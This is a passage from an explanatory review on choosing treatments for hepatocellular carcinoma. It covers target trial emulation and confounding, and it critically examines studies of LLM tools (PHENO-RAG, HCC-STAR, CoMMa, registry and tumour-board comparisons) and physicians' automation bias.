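### What better design can repair

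Researchers can avoid many of these problems by using target trial emulation. They first write the protocol of the randomised trial they would run if they could, then follow it as closely as existing records allow. According to *Target Trial Emulation and the TARGET Guideline*, researchers using the guideline's 21-item reporting checklist, published in 2025, should specify who is eligible, which treatment strategies they are comparing, how patients are assigned, when follow-up starts and ends, what counts as an outcome and how they will analyse the data.

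To compare transplant with resection, the protocol might include only patients whom surgeons considered fit for both. Follow-up would start on the day of the board meeting, and the strategies would be "resect within two months" and "put on the transplant list". A death on the waiting list would count against the transplant strategy. The comparison would exclude patients with encephalopathy or portal vein invasion, so the program could not make a recommendation for them.

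Errors of this kind are common. Hansford, McAuley and Cashin (2025), in *Improving reporting of observational studies of interventions*, cite a sample of 200 observational drug studies, 70% of which had at least one bias that the researchers had introduced through the design. Similar errors can affect HCC research on surgery for tumours that were unresectable until drugs shrank them. *Conversion hepatectomy and survival in initially unresectable hepatocellular carcinoma* reviews 14 studies that compared patients who went on to have surgery with patients who did not. Some measured survival from the start of drug treatment, and others only from the point when a patient had responded or become eligible for surgery. In studies that measured from the start of drug treatment, everyone in the surgery group had to live long enough to have the operation, while the other group included people who died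 in the first weeks.

Researchers check positivity by estimating each patient's propensity score, the probability of receiving a given treatment based on recorded characteristics, and checking how much its distribution overlaps between the two treatment groups. If patients like the invented one had a 2% chance of resection, the data would contain about one resection for every 49 transplants among them. An analysis that weights patients by the inverse of their probability of receiving the treatment they got would count the one resection patient 50 times. Researchers usually leave such patients out or report that the data cannot support a comparison. Telling a board that there are too few similar patients is more useful than giving it a precise risk that the model extrapolated.

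The same weighting could repair much of the safety score simulation. Of the 413 low-score patients who received either drug in the rule, 262 received the recommended one, so each of those 262 would count 413/262 = 1.58 times. Of the 251 high-score patients, 101 received the recommended drug, and each would count 2.49 times. The guided and non-guided groups would then have the same mix of scores, and any remaining difference between them would be more likely to come from the drugs. *Partial Hepatectomy and Ablation for Survival of Early-Stage Hepatocellular Carcinoma Patients* (Wang, Im and colleagues, 2024) used propensity weighting in this way to emulate a trial of resection against ablation with US registry and insurance data.

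Neither weighting nor a careful protocol can adjust for something that nobody recorded. Sensitivity analysis instead asks how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain the result. A common measure is the E-value, which for a risk ratio RR above 1 is

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

In the earlier example of robust and frail patients, 44% of those who didn't have surgery died, compared with 26% of those who did, so the risk ratio is 1.69 and the E-value is 2.8. An unrecorded factor could explain the whole difference if it were 2.8 times as common in one group and multiplied the risk of death by 2.8. Frailty in that example was four times as common among patients without surgery and multiplied the risk by 2.5, which was also enough to explain the difference. Because the E-value gives only the required strength, someone who knows the patients has to judge whether a factor that strong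 is plausible. In the choice between a transplant and resection, liver anatomy and fitness for surgery plainly could be that strong.

Target trial emulation is most attractive where no trial has compared the options directly. *Comparative effectiveness of two first-line, ICI-based regimens for advanced HCC* uses it to compare atezolizumab plus bevacizumab with tremelimumab plus durvalumab, two of the combinations that BCLC leaves unranked. How far a board should trust such results is still debated. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, a systematic review, is cautiously optimistic and finds emulations most useful when they can follow a trial closely. Vart (2026), in *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?*, objects to the name because observational data cannot reproduce random assignment or blinding. Kim and colleagues want randomised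 trials for patients on the borderline between transplant and resection.

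## Using language models to read notes and apply guidelines

Prediction models need a table of values, but much of a patient's record is prose, such as clinic letters and radiologists' reports on scans. A large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, can take this prose as input and write a treatment proposal. Most LLM tools for HCC work roughly as a junior doctor does when preparing a case, by finding the relevant facts, looking up the guideline and applying it. They do not compare the patient's expected outcomes under different treatments.

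### From a clinic letter to a proposal

A typical tool first searches the notes for the facts that guidelines depend on, such as tumour size and ECOG score, and puts them in a short list. It then searches a guideline for passages relevant to those facts. The LLM receives the facts, the passages and an instruction to choose a treatment, and writes a proposal with reasons. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. One advantage is that a hospital can replace an old guideline with a new one without retraining the model.

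Most of these tools use the radiologist's report as input, not the scan. HCC-STAR, from Cui and colleagues, also works from the text of the record. If the radiologist does not mention that a tumour lies against the bowel, which could rule out ablation, the LLM cannot take it into account.

To search the guideline, the program converts the patient's summary and each guideline paragraph into lists of numbers called embeddings. Texts with similar meanings should get similar lists. A common way to compare two lists, a and b, is cosine similarity:

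cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the patient's summary is (3, 1), a paragraph on TACE is (2, 1) and a paragraph on follow-up after a transplant is (1, 3). The similarities are 7/7.07 = 0.99 and 6/10 = 0.60, so the program retrieves the paragraph on TACE. A high similarity means only that two texts cover similar subjects, so a paragraph on patients who should not have TACE may score as high as one on patients who should.

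An error in the first step carries through the rest. Suppose the hypothetical patient's latest letter says that he is ECOG 0 today but was ECOG 1 in March, when he had a chest infection, and the program extracts the 1. The wrong score changes his BCLC stage from B to C, so the search returns passages on advanced disease, and the LLM proposes an immunotherapy combination instead of TACE. If he has varices and the combination includes bevacizumab, it could also cause bleeding.

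The written explanation would look sound, and a physician who looked up the cited passage would find it genuine. Only someone who compared the extracted score with the letter would see the error. A program can make this comparison easier by showing the original sentence and its date beside each extracted fact.

Small error rates also compound. If a tool extracts 12 facts about each patient and gets each fact right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will get all 12 right for only 54% of patients (0.95¹²).

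### How PHENO-RAG extracts facts

Celsa, Giuffrè and colleagues (2025), in *PHENO-RAG*, tested such a tool on 489 reports about 424 patients at the University Hospital of Palermo. They ran eight LLMs on local computers so that patient data did not have to go to an outside company. GPT-oss-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, performed best.

The LLM first tried to extract each fact from the text. If it returned "not reported", a simpler program searched for fixed patterns, such as the word "nodule" followed by a number and "mm". This program also looked for words such as "no" or "without" within three words of a key term, a check that can miss a negation or apply it to the wrong term. In "no clear evidence of portal vein thrombosis", the "no" is four words away from the term, so the program would record a thrombosis. In "portal vein thrombosis, no ascites", it might apply the "no"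 to the thrombosis and record that there was none.

Celsa and colleagues used portal vein thrombosis as one of their patterns for vascular invasion. People with cirrhosis can also develop clots in this vein that contain no tumour. If a program treats such a clot as invasion, it moves the patient to stage C.

Two physicians labelled 100 of the reports by hand, and a third settled their disagreements. The researchers compared the program's output with these labels for 12 items. For the six yes-or-no items, they used the F1 score, which combines the share of the program's positive findings that are correct with the share of actual positives that it finds. The median F1 was 0.62 for the pattern search alone, 0.85 for GPT-oss-120B alone and 0.92 for both together. For the six numerical items, the median ICC (the agreement measure used earlier for repeated tumour outlines) was 0.93 with the combined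 method.

The weakest results were for facts that can determine the stage. The F1 was 0.80 for metastatic disease, and the ICC was 0.78 for the largest tumour's diameter. An F1 of 0.80 could mean that the program misses one in five patients with metastases and that one in five of the patients it flags has none.

The 12 items omitted the number of tumours, which the Palermo physicians used in their decisions. Without it, the invented patient might appear to have a single 4.5 cm tumour. That would put him in stage A, where resection is a standard option.

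Extraction may also be harder at other hospitals. The Palermo reports came from a web platform that generates a standard document for physicians to edit, so they probably had a more regular layout than ordinary clinic letters.

### What the guideline passages added

Celsa and colleagues compared each proposal with the physicians' decision, using seven categories: transplant, resection, ablation, arterial treatment, drugs, supportive care and continued follow-up. They also added or removed parts of the system to see what each one contributed. Researchers call this an ablation study, a term unrelated to tumour ablation. The table shows how often GPT-oss-120B matched the physicians' decision.

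| What the model received | Original report | Extracted facts |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 28.8% | 38.0% |
| Instructions and ten example cases | 43.4% | 46.8% |
| Instructions, ten examples and guideline passages | 55.0% | 86.5% |

With only the original reports, GPT-oss-120B matched slightly fewer decisions than a program that answered "drugs" for every patient, which would have matched 30.9%.

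Adding guideline passages raised agreement by 40 percentage points when the model had the extracted facts, but by only 12 points when it had the original report. This may be because a short list of facts makes a better search query than a long narrative. The study did not test guideline passages without examples, so it does not show whether the examples were still necessary once the passages were added.

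Model size mattered too. With every aid, the smaller GPT-oss-20B reached only 62.4%, and Falcon-7B, the weakest of the eight, reached 42.3%.

The 86.5% agreement appears to include the ten examples, because Celsa and colleagues drew them from the same database and calculated agreement over all 489 reports. The examples could add at most two percentage points. The researchers also ran the model at a temperature of 0.8, which adds randomness to its choice of words, so a second run could recommend a different treatment for some patients.

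The retrieved passages came from a 2018 European guideline and a paper on ranking treatments. The guideline predates the immunotherapy combinations that are now the first choice for stage C. Because the study put all drugs in one category, a proposal based on outdated drug advice could still count as a match.

### Deciding who needs a tumour board

PHENO-RAG also graded each case's complexity as low, moderate or high and assessed whether the case needed a tumour board. Its complexity grade matched the physicians' grade in 88.6% of cases, whereas answering "moderate" every time would have matched in 55.6%.

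It is unclear what those grades measured. Drugs accounted for 31% of decisions in all three complexity groups, and supportive care for 19% to 20%. The other treatments were spread almost as evenly. Even if complexity had nothing to do with treatment, chance alone would usually produce larger differences.

PHENO-RAG correctly judged whether a case needed discussion by the hospital's board only 66.9% of the time. The board had discussed 63 cases, so a program that always answered "no" would have been right about 85% to 87% of the time, depending on whether the total is the number of patients or reports. That program would be useless because it would never refer anyone, so accuracy is a poor measure when one answer is much more common than the other.

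The tool was wrong in 162 cases. At most 63 of these were patients it failed to refer, so at least 99 were patients it recommended referring although the hospital had not. These unnecessary referrals waste specialists' time, but a missed referral is more dangerous because the patient's case skips the meeting at which someone might notice that the proposed treatment is wrong.

A single error can also cause both kinds of mistake. If extraction misses the invented patient's second tumour, the tool may propose resection and also class him as a simple case that does not need the board. The Palermo board discussed only two of the 95 cases in which physicians chose supportive care, so a tool that copied this pattern would rarely refer such patients to the board.

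Celsa and colleagues suggest that the tool did poorly because guidelines recommend discussing nearly every patient, while a busy hospital has to choose which ones to discuss. When GPT-oss-120B was given only the original reports, without examples or guideline passages, it was right in 18.2% of cases. This is possible only if it recommended the board for most patients, which fits their point about guidelines.

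The hospital's referrals are also an imperfect standard. Physicians graded 104 cases as highly complex, so at least 41 apparently never went to the board. A tool that referred them would be marked wrong, even if a discussion would have helped. Celsa and colleagues conclude that the tool is suitable for prioritising cases but not for deciding automatically which ones are discussed.

### Three chatbots and 13,614 Korean patients

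Unlike PHENO-RAG's evaluation, *Evaluating the clinical utility of large language models for hepatocellular carcinoma treatment* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) looked at survival. It used data from 13,614 people in a Korean registry who were diagnosed between 2008 and 2020. The researchers asked ChatGPT 4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 to choose a treatment for each patient, then compared the choices with the treatments the patients had received. The models' choices did not affect anyone's care.

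The researchers gave each LLM a spreadsheet of patients, a description of its columns and the guidelines in force when the patients were diagnosed, so the study did not test how well LLMs read notes. They instructed each model to act as the attending physician and enter one treatment per patient in a new column. A chatbot may complete such a task by writing a few general rules and applying them to every row instead of considering each patient in turn.

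ChatGPT matched the actual treatment in 31.1% of patients, Gemini in 32.7% and Claude in 26.8%. In 55% of patients, none of the three matched it.

The next table shows hazard ratios for death in patients whose treatment matched a model's choice, compared with patients whose treatment did not. Yang and colleagues adjusted the ratios for other clinical factors. Brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

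| BCLC stage | Patients | Matched ChatGPT | ChatGPT 4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,064 | 28% | 0.74 (0.67–0.83) | 0.90 (0.82–0.99) | 0.85 (0.77–0.94) |
| B | 5,265 | 39% | 1.01 (0.94–1.08) | 1.15 (1.08–1.23) | 1.06 |
| C | 4,285 | 24% | 1.65 (1.52–1.79) | 1.59 (1.47–1.71) | 1.48 (1.37–1.61) |

Patients whose treatment matched a model's choice lived longer in stage A but died sooner in stage C. In stage B, the invented patient's stage, there was little difference, except that patients who matched Gemini did somewhat worse. The table omits the interval for Claude in stage B because the published interval is inconsistent with its hazard ratio.

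### Why the association reverses

Yang and colleagues trained decision trees to imitate the physicians' choices and each model's choices, then compared which variables the trees relied on. BCLC stage was the most important variable in every tree. The next most important were platelet count and INR for physicians, which reflect portal hypertension and liver function, and tumour features such as size for the three models.

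The patients' blood tests fit this pattern. In stage A, ChatGPT often recommended surgery for patients who had received TACE. Patients whose treatment differed from its choice had worse liver function, with an average albumin of 38 g/L compared with 41 in the matched group, and fewer platelets. In stage C, physicians often chose TACE where ChatGPT recommended drugs or supportive care. Here the mismatched patients had better liver function, and only 24% had cancer outside the liver, compared with 62% of the matched patients.

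The researchers conclude that the models applied the guideline based on the tumour, while physicians also considered how much treatment the liver could tolerate. That is plausible, but the survival results do not show that following a model's advice would help patients with stage A disease or harm those with stage C.

A program that gave every patient in a stage the same answer could produce both associations. If it recommended resection for everyone in stage A, and surgeons operated only on patients with good liver function, the patients whose treatment matched the advice would live longer, even if resection worked no better than TACE. If it recommended drugs for everyone in stage C, and physicians gave TACE to the patients with better liver function, the patients whose treatment matched the advice would have worse liver function and die sooner.

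This is confounding by indication again. The ChatGPT results show that adjusting for recorded differences between patients reduced it. In stage A, the hazard ratio was 0.63 before adjustment, 0.74 after it and 0.85 with propensity weighting, so more than half of the apparent benefit disappeared. In stage C, the hazard ratio fell from 2.27 to 1.65 and then 1.51. The registry did not record where the tumour was or whether a surgeon could remove it, so some confounding probably remains.

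The researchers also compared patients who had received the same treatment, and those whose treatment matched the model's choice did not consistently live longer. In stage A, for example, ablation patients for whom the model had also chosen ablation did no better than ablation patients in general. If surgery or ablation lengthens life more than TACE does in stage A, some of the association between matching and survival may be real, but it would be evidence about those treatments rather than about the model's ability to choose patients for them.

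The staging may also have affected the results. The study placed every patient in stage A, B or C, although 367 had an ECOG score of 3 or 4, which BCLC assigns to stage D. If many of them were placed in stage C, some of the matches in that stage were cases where the model and the physician both chose supportive care for someone close to death.

The ECOG rule also seems to have been applied loosely to patients who scored 1 or more. There were 6,841 of them, but stage C had only 4,285 patients, so at least 2,556 of them were in stage A or B. Physicians may have judged that these patients' symptoms did not come from the cancer. The invented patient could therefore have stayed in stage B in this registry even with an ECOG score of 1.

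### Newer models at a German tumour board

Yang and colleagues ran their models in March 2025, and newer versions have since replaced all three. *Large Language Models for Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making in Primary Liver Tumors* (Palzer, Genchev and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both released in early 2026. The test used the forms that physicians had submitted to the tumour board in Aachen for 50 newly diagnosed HCC patients in 2022 and 2023.

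GPT-5.4 matched the board in 33 cases (66%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 19 (38%). With only 50 patients, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at roughly 52% to 78% and 26% to 52%. The researchers also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. A program that always gives the same answer has a kappa of 0, even if its raw agreement is high. Kappa was 0.60 for GPT-5.4 and 0.31 for Claude.

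Claude scored lower largely because it often recommended more tests before treatment, as it did in 17 of its 31 mismatches. The prompt allowed this if the tests were essential, but the board had chosen a treatment or watchful waiting for every HCC patient, so each of these responses counted as a mismatch. Claude's choice matched the board's for 19 of the other 33 patients (58%).

Some of the requests may have been sensible. The ECOG score was missing for five of the 50 patients, and the physicians at the meeting may have known things the form did not mention. For the invented patient, asking for an endoscopy before choosing bevacizumab would be good practice. The researchers sorted the models' answers into categories but did not have independent experts judge their quality, so the study cannot show how many requests were reasonable.

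GPT-5.4 had the opposite tendency. It recommended "local therapy", the study's combined category for ablation and TACE, for 17 patients. These included all six patients for whom the board chose local therapy, but the board preferred other options for the remaining 11, including surgery for three and a transplant for two. GPT-5.4's perfect score for local therapy partly reflects how often it recommended it.

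The test conditions could have affected both models' advice. The researchers entered all the cases one after another in a single chat, so details from one patient might have influenced the advice for the next. They ran each case once and did not use the models' extended reasoning modes. The models may also have had access to evidence published after the board met. That could have improved their advice, but if the newer evidence favoured a different treatment from the board's, better advice would have counted as a mismatch.

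### CoMMa's eight yes-or-no answers

*CoMMa* (Wu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) divides the patient's record among four programs, called agents. One agent receives the MRI findings, another the tumour categories used in the US transplant system, a third the ECOG, Child-Pugh and MELD scores, and the fourth laboratory data. The HCC data came from 116 patients at a North American hospital and included 24 variables. All of these are text, including the findings from MRI reports, although the paper describes them as multimodal.

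In CoMMa, an LLM converts each agent's text into numbers, and a small trained network turns these into a score for each of eight options, ranging from TACE to palliative care. Each agent then adjusts its scores using the average of the other agents' scores. CoMMa gives each agent a weight for each option, with the weights adding up to 1, and adds up the weighted scores. During training, it learns to give more weight to agents whose removal makes the predictions worse.

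Suppose the four agents score TACE for the invented patient at 1.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, with weights of 0.3, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1. The total is 0.62, which converts to a probability of 65%. If the program wrongly reads his ECOG score as 1, the third agent's score might fall from 0.4 to −1.0. With the same weights, the total is then −0.08, or 48%, which is below the 50% cut-off for recommending TACE. A physician could see that the agent given the ECOG score had half of the weight and decide to check that entry, but could not tell from the weights that it was wrong.

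CoMMa's best accuracy for HCC was 79.5%, but this is not comparable with the agreement figures from Palermo or Aachen because Wu and colleagues treat each of the eight options as a separate yes-or-no question and average the results. If the board chose only TACE and the program recommended only ablation, the program would be wrong about those two options and right about the other six, so it would score 75% for that patient despite recommending a different treatment. If the board always chose exactly one option, a program that rejected all eight would score 87.5%, which is higher than CoMMa's accuracy.

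The AUROC is more useful here because a program can't score well on it by rejecting every treatment. CoMMa's AUROC averaged 0.71 across treatments, so the program has some ability to rank patients by how suitable the board thought they were for each option.

The system's advantage over simpler ones is uncertain. Wu and colleagues set aside a quarter of the patients for testing, or about 29 people, and repeated the experiment with three random seeds. GPT-4.1 was 78.4% accurate with a single prompt, compared with 79.5% for the system. Over 29 patients and eight options, that difference is fewer than three yes-or-no answers.

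### Why agreement differs so widely

The studies differ in almost everything that affects agreement:

| Study | What the model received | Compared with | Agreement on treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celsa and colleagues | Reports or extracted facts, with or without examples and guideline passages | Physicians' decision, seven categories | 29–87% (best model) |
| Yang and colleagues | Registry spreadsheet and guidelines | Treatment received | 27–33% |
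| Palzer and colleagues | Tumour board forms | Board's recommendation, nine categories | 38% and 66% |
| Wu and colleagues | 24 variables as text | Board's recommendation, eight yes-or-no questions | 80% (not comparable) |

Newer models may explain some of the differences, but Celsa and colleagues raised agreement from 29% to 87% with the same model and the same patients. Their prompt also included ten local cases with the physicians' decisions. These cases may have taught the model some of the hospital's habits, which would raise agreement in Palermo without improving the advice elsewhere.

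How a study defines a match matters just as much. If the invented patient's board chose TACE and a tool recommended ablation, Palzer and colleagues would count a match because both are local therapies, but Celsa and colleagues and Yang and colleagues would count a mismatch. In stage A of the Korean study, 876 of the mismatches with ChatGPT were swaps between surgery and ablation, both standard for that stage. Counting these as matches would have raised agreement in stage A from 28% to about 50%. Yang and colleagues say that differences in drug type did not count against a model, yet their list of common disagreements includes 87 stage C patients who received sorafenib when ChatGPT had recommended lenvatinib.

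A model's measured agreement also depends on whether its suggestions are compared with a board's recommendations or with the treatments patients received. The Aachen board recommended surgery for four patients for whom GPT-5.4 had suggested something else. Two had surgery, which removed the whole tumour in both. A third had radiotherapy. The fourth had TACE, as GPT-5.4 had suggested, so that suggestion counts as a match only when compared with the treatment received.

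The mix of cases can make a tool look better than it is. *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology*, which covers cancers of the liver, pancreas and bile ducts, reports roughly 60% to 70% agreement with the board's decisions. But the board chose chemotherapy in 77 of 107 cases, so a program that always recommended it would have agreed 72% of the time. In Palermo, 91 of the 489 decisions were to continue follow-up, often because the patient's last treatment had worked completely. Recognising those patients is easier than choosing between TACE and a transplant.

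Even with a fair case mix, 100% agreement would be a questionable target because specialists disagree with each other and sometimes depart from guidelines, as in the BEACON-HCC pilot. A tool that always agreed with one board would repeat its mistakes.

Agreement also treats all mismatches as equally serious. In the Korean study, ChatGPT recommended surgery for 839 stage A patients who had received ablation, a choice many specialists would accept. It also recommended supportive care for 33 stage A patients whose surgeons had removed the tumour. Those patients would have lost a chance of cure if physicians had followed that advice, but each case counts the same as a swap between surgery and ablation. Specialists could grade the mismatches by potential harm, without knowing which choice was the model's.

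## Keeping the physician's judgement independent

The agreement studies compared an LLM's treatment choice with one that physicians had made without it. In practice, a physician would read the tool's proposal and might change the plan because of it. Patients benefit only if physicians accept correct proposals and reject incorrect ones, and a tool's accuracy does not show whether they do.

### Following, missing and rejecting

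A physician may follow wrong advice from an AI tool. If the tool misreads the invented patient's ECOG score and proposes immunotherapy, a busy physician may agree even though the clinic letter gives a score of 0. A physician may also overlook a problem because the tool did not flag it. If a proposal for atezolizumab with bevacizumab leaves out his low platelet count, his doctors might not order the endoscopy that would find varices. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls the first a commission error and the second an omission error. Both are forms of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice, or to assume nothing is wrong when it flags nothing, instead of checking for oneself.

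Physicians can also reject good advice. A surgeon who distrusts software might dismiss a suggestion to shrink a patient's tumours and then reconsider a transplant, even though that could be the patient's best chance of a cure. Training physicians to doubt every proposal would therefore prevent some errors and cause others.

Researchers can measure two of these errors by recording each physician's answer before and after the advice appears. They count how often physicians changed a wrong answer when the tool was right, and how often they kept a right answer when the tool was wrong. An ideal user would score 100% on both. Omission is harder to measure because the tool has given no advice to accept or reject.

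### What makes each error more likely

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises an older review of research from aviation, medicine and the military. The review attributed over-reliance on automation to how people divide limited attention. Time pressure should make over-reliance worse, since physicians can agree with a proposal in seconds but need minutes to check it against the record.

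People also defer more to advice that is hard to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, and junior staff and non-specialists agree with wrong output more often. Treatment advice is especially hard to verify. A physician can check an ECOG score against the clinic letter, but no document shows whether the invented patient would live longer with TACE or with drugs.

Physicians may check an AI tool's suggestions less carefully if it was right on earlier cases. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were always right, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy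 fell from 81.3% to 24.8% for readers with moderate experience, and from 82.3% to 45.5% for the most experienced. Every reader saw the ten accurate suggestions first, so the experiment does not show how much they contributed to the drop. Physicians could come to trust a liver cancer tool in a similar way if it handled routine follow-up correctly for months before a difficult choice between TACE and a transplant.

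The effect of fluent explanations is less certain. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* argues that an LLM's fluent explanations make its advice seem more credible. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that confident language worsens automation bias, but found no study that tested this directly.

*Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) found that physicians often reject an LLM's advice because they cannot see how it gathered its evidence. Some of that scepticism is justified. In one case from the paper, the LLM suggested infusing a large volume of fluid into a patient with acute kidney injury after heart failure, which could have overloaded the heart.

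### How HCC-STAR learned

HCC-STAR, the language model whose hypothetical survival gain was too weak to rely on, is also the main liver cancer tool that researchers have tested as an assistant to physicians. Cui and colleagues started with the records of about 30,000 patients in SEER, a US cancer registry. SEER records tumour size, spread, some treatments and survival, but the fields they used include no albumin, bilirubin, Child-Pugh score or ECOG score. They had an LLM follow templates and guideline rules to expand each patient's data into something like a hospital note. These notes contain liver function and ECOG scores, so the LLM must have supplied them.

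Three senior clinicians rated 140 of these notes for plausibility, giving an average of 4.81 out of 5, but a plausible note can still be false. If a registry patient died of liver failure after eight months and the LLM described him as Child-Pugh A, the training data would pair a real survival time with invented liver function. A model can learn from the notes how guidelines use liver function, but they are weak evidence of how liver function affects survival. The training data also included text based on real records, which may have reduced the problem.

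Training had two stages. HCC-STAR first learned to imitate worked examples. It then generated several answers to each case, and a scoring program rewarded the better ones. Part of the reward was the share of nine items that the answer got right:

reward for facts = correct items / 9

The nine items were ECOG score, Child-Pugh class, metastasis, tumour in a blood vessel, tumour number, tumour size and the stage under three systems. If an error in the invented patient's ECOG score also changed his BCLC stage, two items would be wrong and this part of the reward would fall to 0.78. None of the items covers varices or portal hypertension, so this part of the training did not encourage HCC-STAR to mention them.

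Cui and colleagues then tested how well HCC-STAR ranked 4,190 Chinese patients by survival. Its C-index was 0.74, compared with 0.68 for BCLC. The differences between HCC-STAR and two general-purpose LLMs, GPT-5 (0.72) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.73), were not statistically significant.

In a separate test, three senior specialists rated answers to 60 cases without knowing which model had written them. HCC-STAR scored higher for overall quality and gave fewer unsafe options than GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model. Its largest advantage was in completeness, which the specialists judged with a checklist that included ECOG score, Child-Pugh score and vascular invasion. As Cui and colleagues point out, HCC-STAR was trained with rewards for reporting many of the same items. The ratings show that its explanations cover what specialists look for, but they don't show whether a physician would notice a wrong explanation.

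### Three residents and four attendings

The comparison with physicians used the same 60 cases. Three residents with one to five years of experience and four attendings with five to ten years first chose treatments on their own, then chose again while able to see HCC-STAR's ranking and reasoning.

| | Residents | Attendings | HCC-STAR alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice right, unaided | 63.3% | 66.7% | 79.2% |
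| First choice right, assisted | 73.0% | 63.2% | – |
| Top-two accuracy, unaided | 72.5% | 80.0% | 88.3% |
| Top-two accuracy, assisted | 86.8% | 88.3% | – |
| Time per case, unaided | 26.3 s | 59.2 s | – |
| Time per case, assisted | 23.5 s | 27.4 s | – |

According to the abstract, HCC-STAR helps residents and attendings make more accurate decisions faster. But only the residents improved on their first choice, which usually determines the treatment. The attendings took less than half as long, but their first choice was right slightly less often. Their top-two accuracy improved, perhaps because they listed the tool's suggestions second.

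These differences are uncertain. If each physician judged all 60 cases, the attendings made 240 decisions in each session, and their decline amounts to about eight decisions. If all the decisions were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the change would run from about −12 to +5 percentage points for the attendings and from about 0 to +19 for the residents. The true uncertainty is probably larger because only seven people made the decisions. The main text gives no confidence intervals for their results. The assisted percentages also do not match whole numbers of correct answers out of 180 or 240, and 79.2% of 60 is 47.5 cases. Some answers may be missing, or the scores may include partial credit or averages over several runs.

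Another problem is that, although case order was random, the unaided session always came first and the assisted one followed at least two weeks later. No group read the cases twice without the tool, so some of the residents' improvement and some of the attendings' extra speed could come from having seen the cases before. Even so, a physician reading 240 words a minute could read only about 110 words in 27.4 seconds, which is probably less than the case description alone.

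The attendings' published averages are compatible with automation bias but do not establish it, because they are also compatible with the advice having no influence. HCC-STAR's first choice was right for about 190 of the attendings' 240 decisions and wrong for about 50. If the attendings were right in 80% of the 190 and none of the 50, which would be extreme automation bias, they would have made 152 right choices. They would also have made about 152 if the advice had no influence and they were right 63% of the time in both groups.

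The averages do show that the attendings often didn't follow good advice. They scored 63.2%, but would have scored 79.2% if they had copied the tool's first choice every time. In at least 16% of decisions, then, the tool's first choice was right and theirs was wrong.

### From ablation to resection

Cui and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a 44-year-old man who had hepatitis B, cirrhosis and a single tumour measuring 1.2 by 2.0 cm near the surface of the liver. He was ECOG 0 and Child-Pugh A. An attending physician first chose ablation after 79 seconds. With HCC-STAR's reasoning on the screen, the same physician chose resection after 18 seconds. Cui and colleagues counted this as a corrected error.

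Resection was counted as correct because a panel of senior specialists had ranked it first. Cui and colleagues describe the panel's method in two ways, as a majority vote of three and as independent rankings followed by adjudication. Both methods rely on expert opinion, and nobody knows whether this man would have lived longer after resection. According to HCC-STAR's own explanation, ablation was a reasonable alternative, and survival after resection was comparable or slightly better.

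The panel's answer also matches the training material, which followed Chinese guidance in ranking resection above ablation for single tumours of up to 3 cm. BCLC accepts either treatment for such a small tumour. Both HCC-STAR and the reference answer put the patient in BCLC stage A, although a single tumour of no more than 2 cm with preserved liver function belongs in stage 0. The attending agreed with an explanation that contained this mistake, though the mistake may not have affected the treatment.

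His clotting results are a more serious problem. The record gives a prothrombin time, the number of seconds his blood plasma takes to clot in a standard test, of 24.9 seconds, and an INR of 0.99. INR is calculated from prothrombin time:

INR = (patient's time / normal time)^ISI

The ISI corrects for the laboratory's reagent and is often close to 1. Median prothrombin times at the 12 hospitals in the study ranged from 11.7 to 13.2 seconds. With a normal time of 12.5 seconds and an ISI of 1, a prothrombin time of 24.9 seconds would give an INR of about 2.0. An INR of 0.99 means the patient's time was almost exactly normal, so at least one of the two numbers is probably wrong. Someone may have entered the result of a different clotting test, the APTT, for which 24.9 seconds would be unremarkable.

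If the prothrombin time was right, the patient was Child-Pugh class B, not A. Clotting delayed by more than six seconds scores three points, which would bring his total to at least 7. His team would also have had to investigate his clotting before operating or inserting an ablation needle.

HCC-STAR's output mentioned the mismatch, attributed the long prothrombin time to the test method, and recommended repeating the test before surgery. But it kept the patient in class A and ranked resection first. The attending agreed within 18 seconds. It would have been safer to settle the clotting result before choosing between the treatments.

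### Pathologists with right and wrong advice

An earlier liver cancer experiment shows the effect of wrong output more clearly. In *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification*, Kiani, Uyumazturk and colleagues (2020) asked 11 pathologists to distinguish HCC from cholangiocarcinoma, a cancer of the bile ducts, on 80 tissue slides. The diagnosis affects treatment because transplantation is an accepted option for HCC but often unsuitable for cholangiocarcinoma. Each pathologist read every slide twice, at least two weeks apart, once with a neural network's output and once without. They had the output for half of the first readings, which balances the practice effect that complicates HCC-STAR's results.

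The pathologists were right in 790 of 880 readings without assistance and 804 of 880 with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. This small gain was the net result of two large, opposite effects. Assistance multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 4.3 when the network was right and by 0.25 when it was wrong. For a pathologist with a 90% chance of being right alone, that chance would rise to about 97% in the first case and fall to about 69% in the second.

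Pathologists of every experience level were affected, including specialists in digestive diseases. The effect looked strongest for poorly differentiated tumours, whose cells no longer resemble the tissue they came from. Pathologists were right about 76% of these slides without help, 95% with help from the network when it was right, and 31% with its help when it was wrong. The 31% exaggerates the harm somewhat, because slides that mislead a network may also be harder for pathologists. The odds ratios are better evidence because they compare readings of the same slides with and without assistance.

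A recent review, *Artificial Intelligence in Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, calls the experiment one of the clearest demonstrations in liver pathology that AI can both help and harm.

### Experiments with deliberately flawed advice

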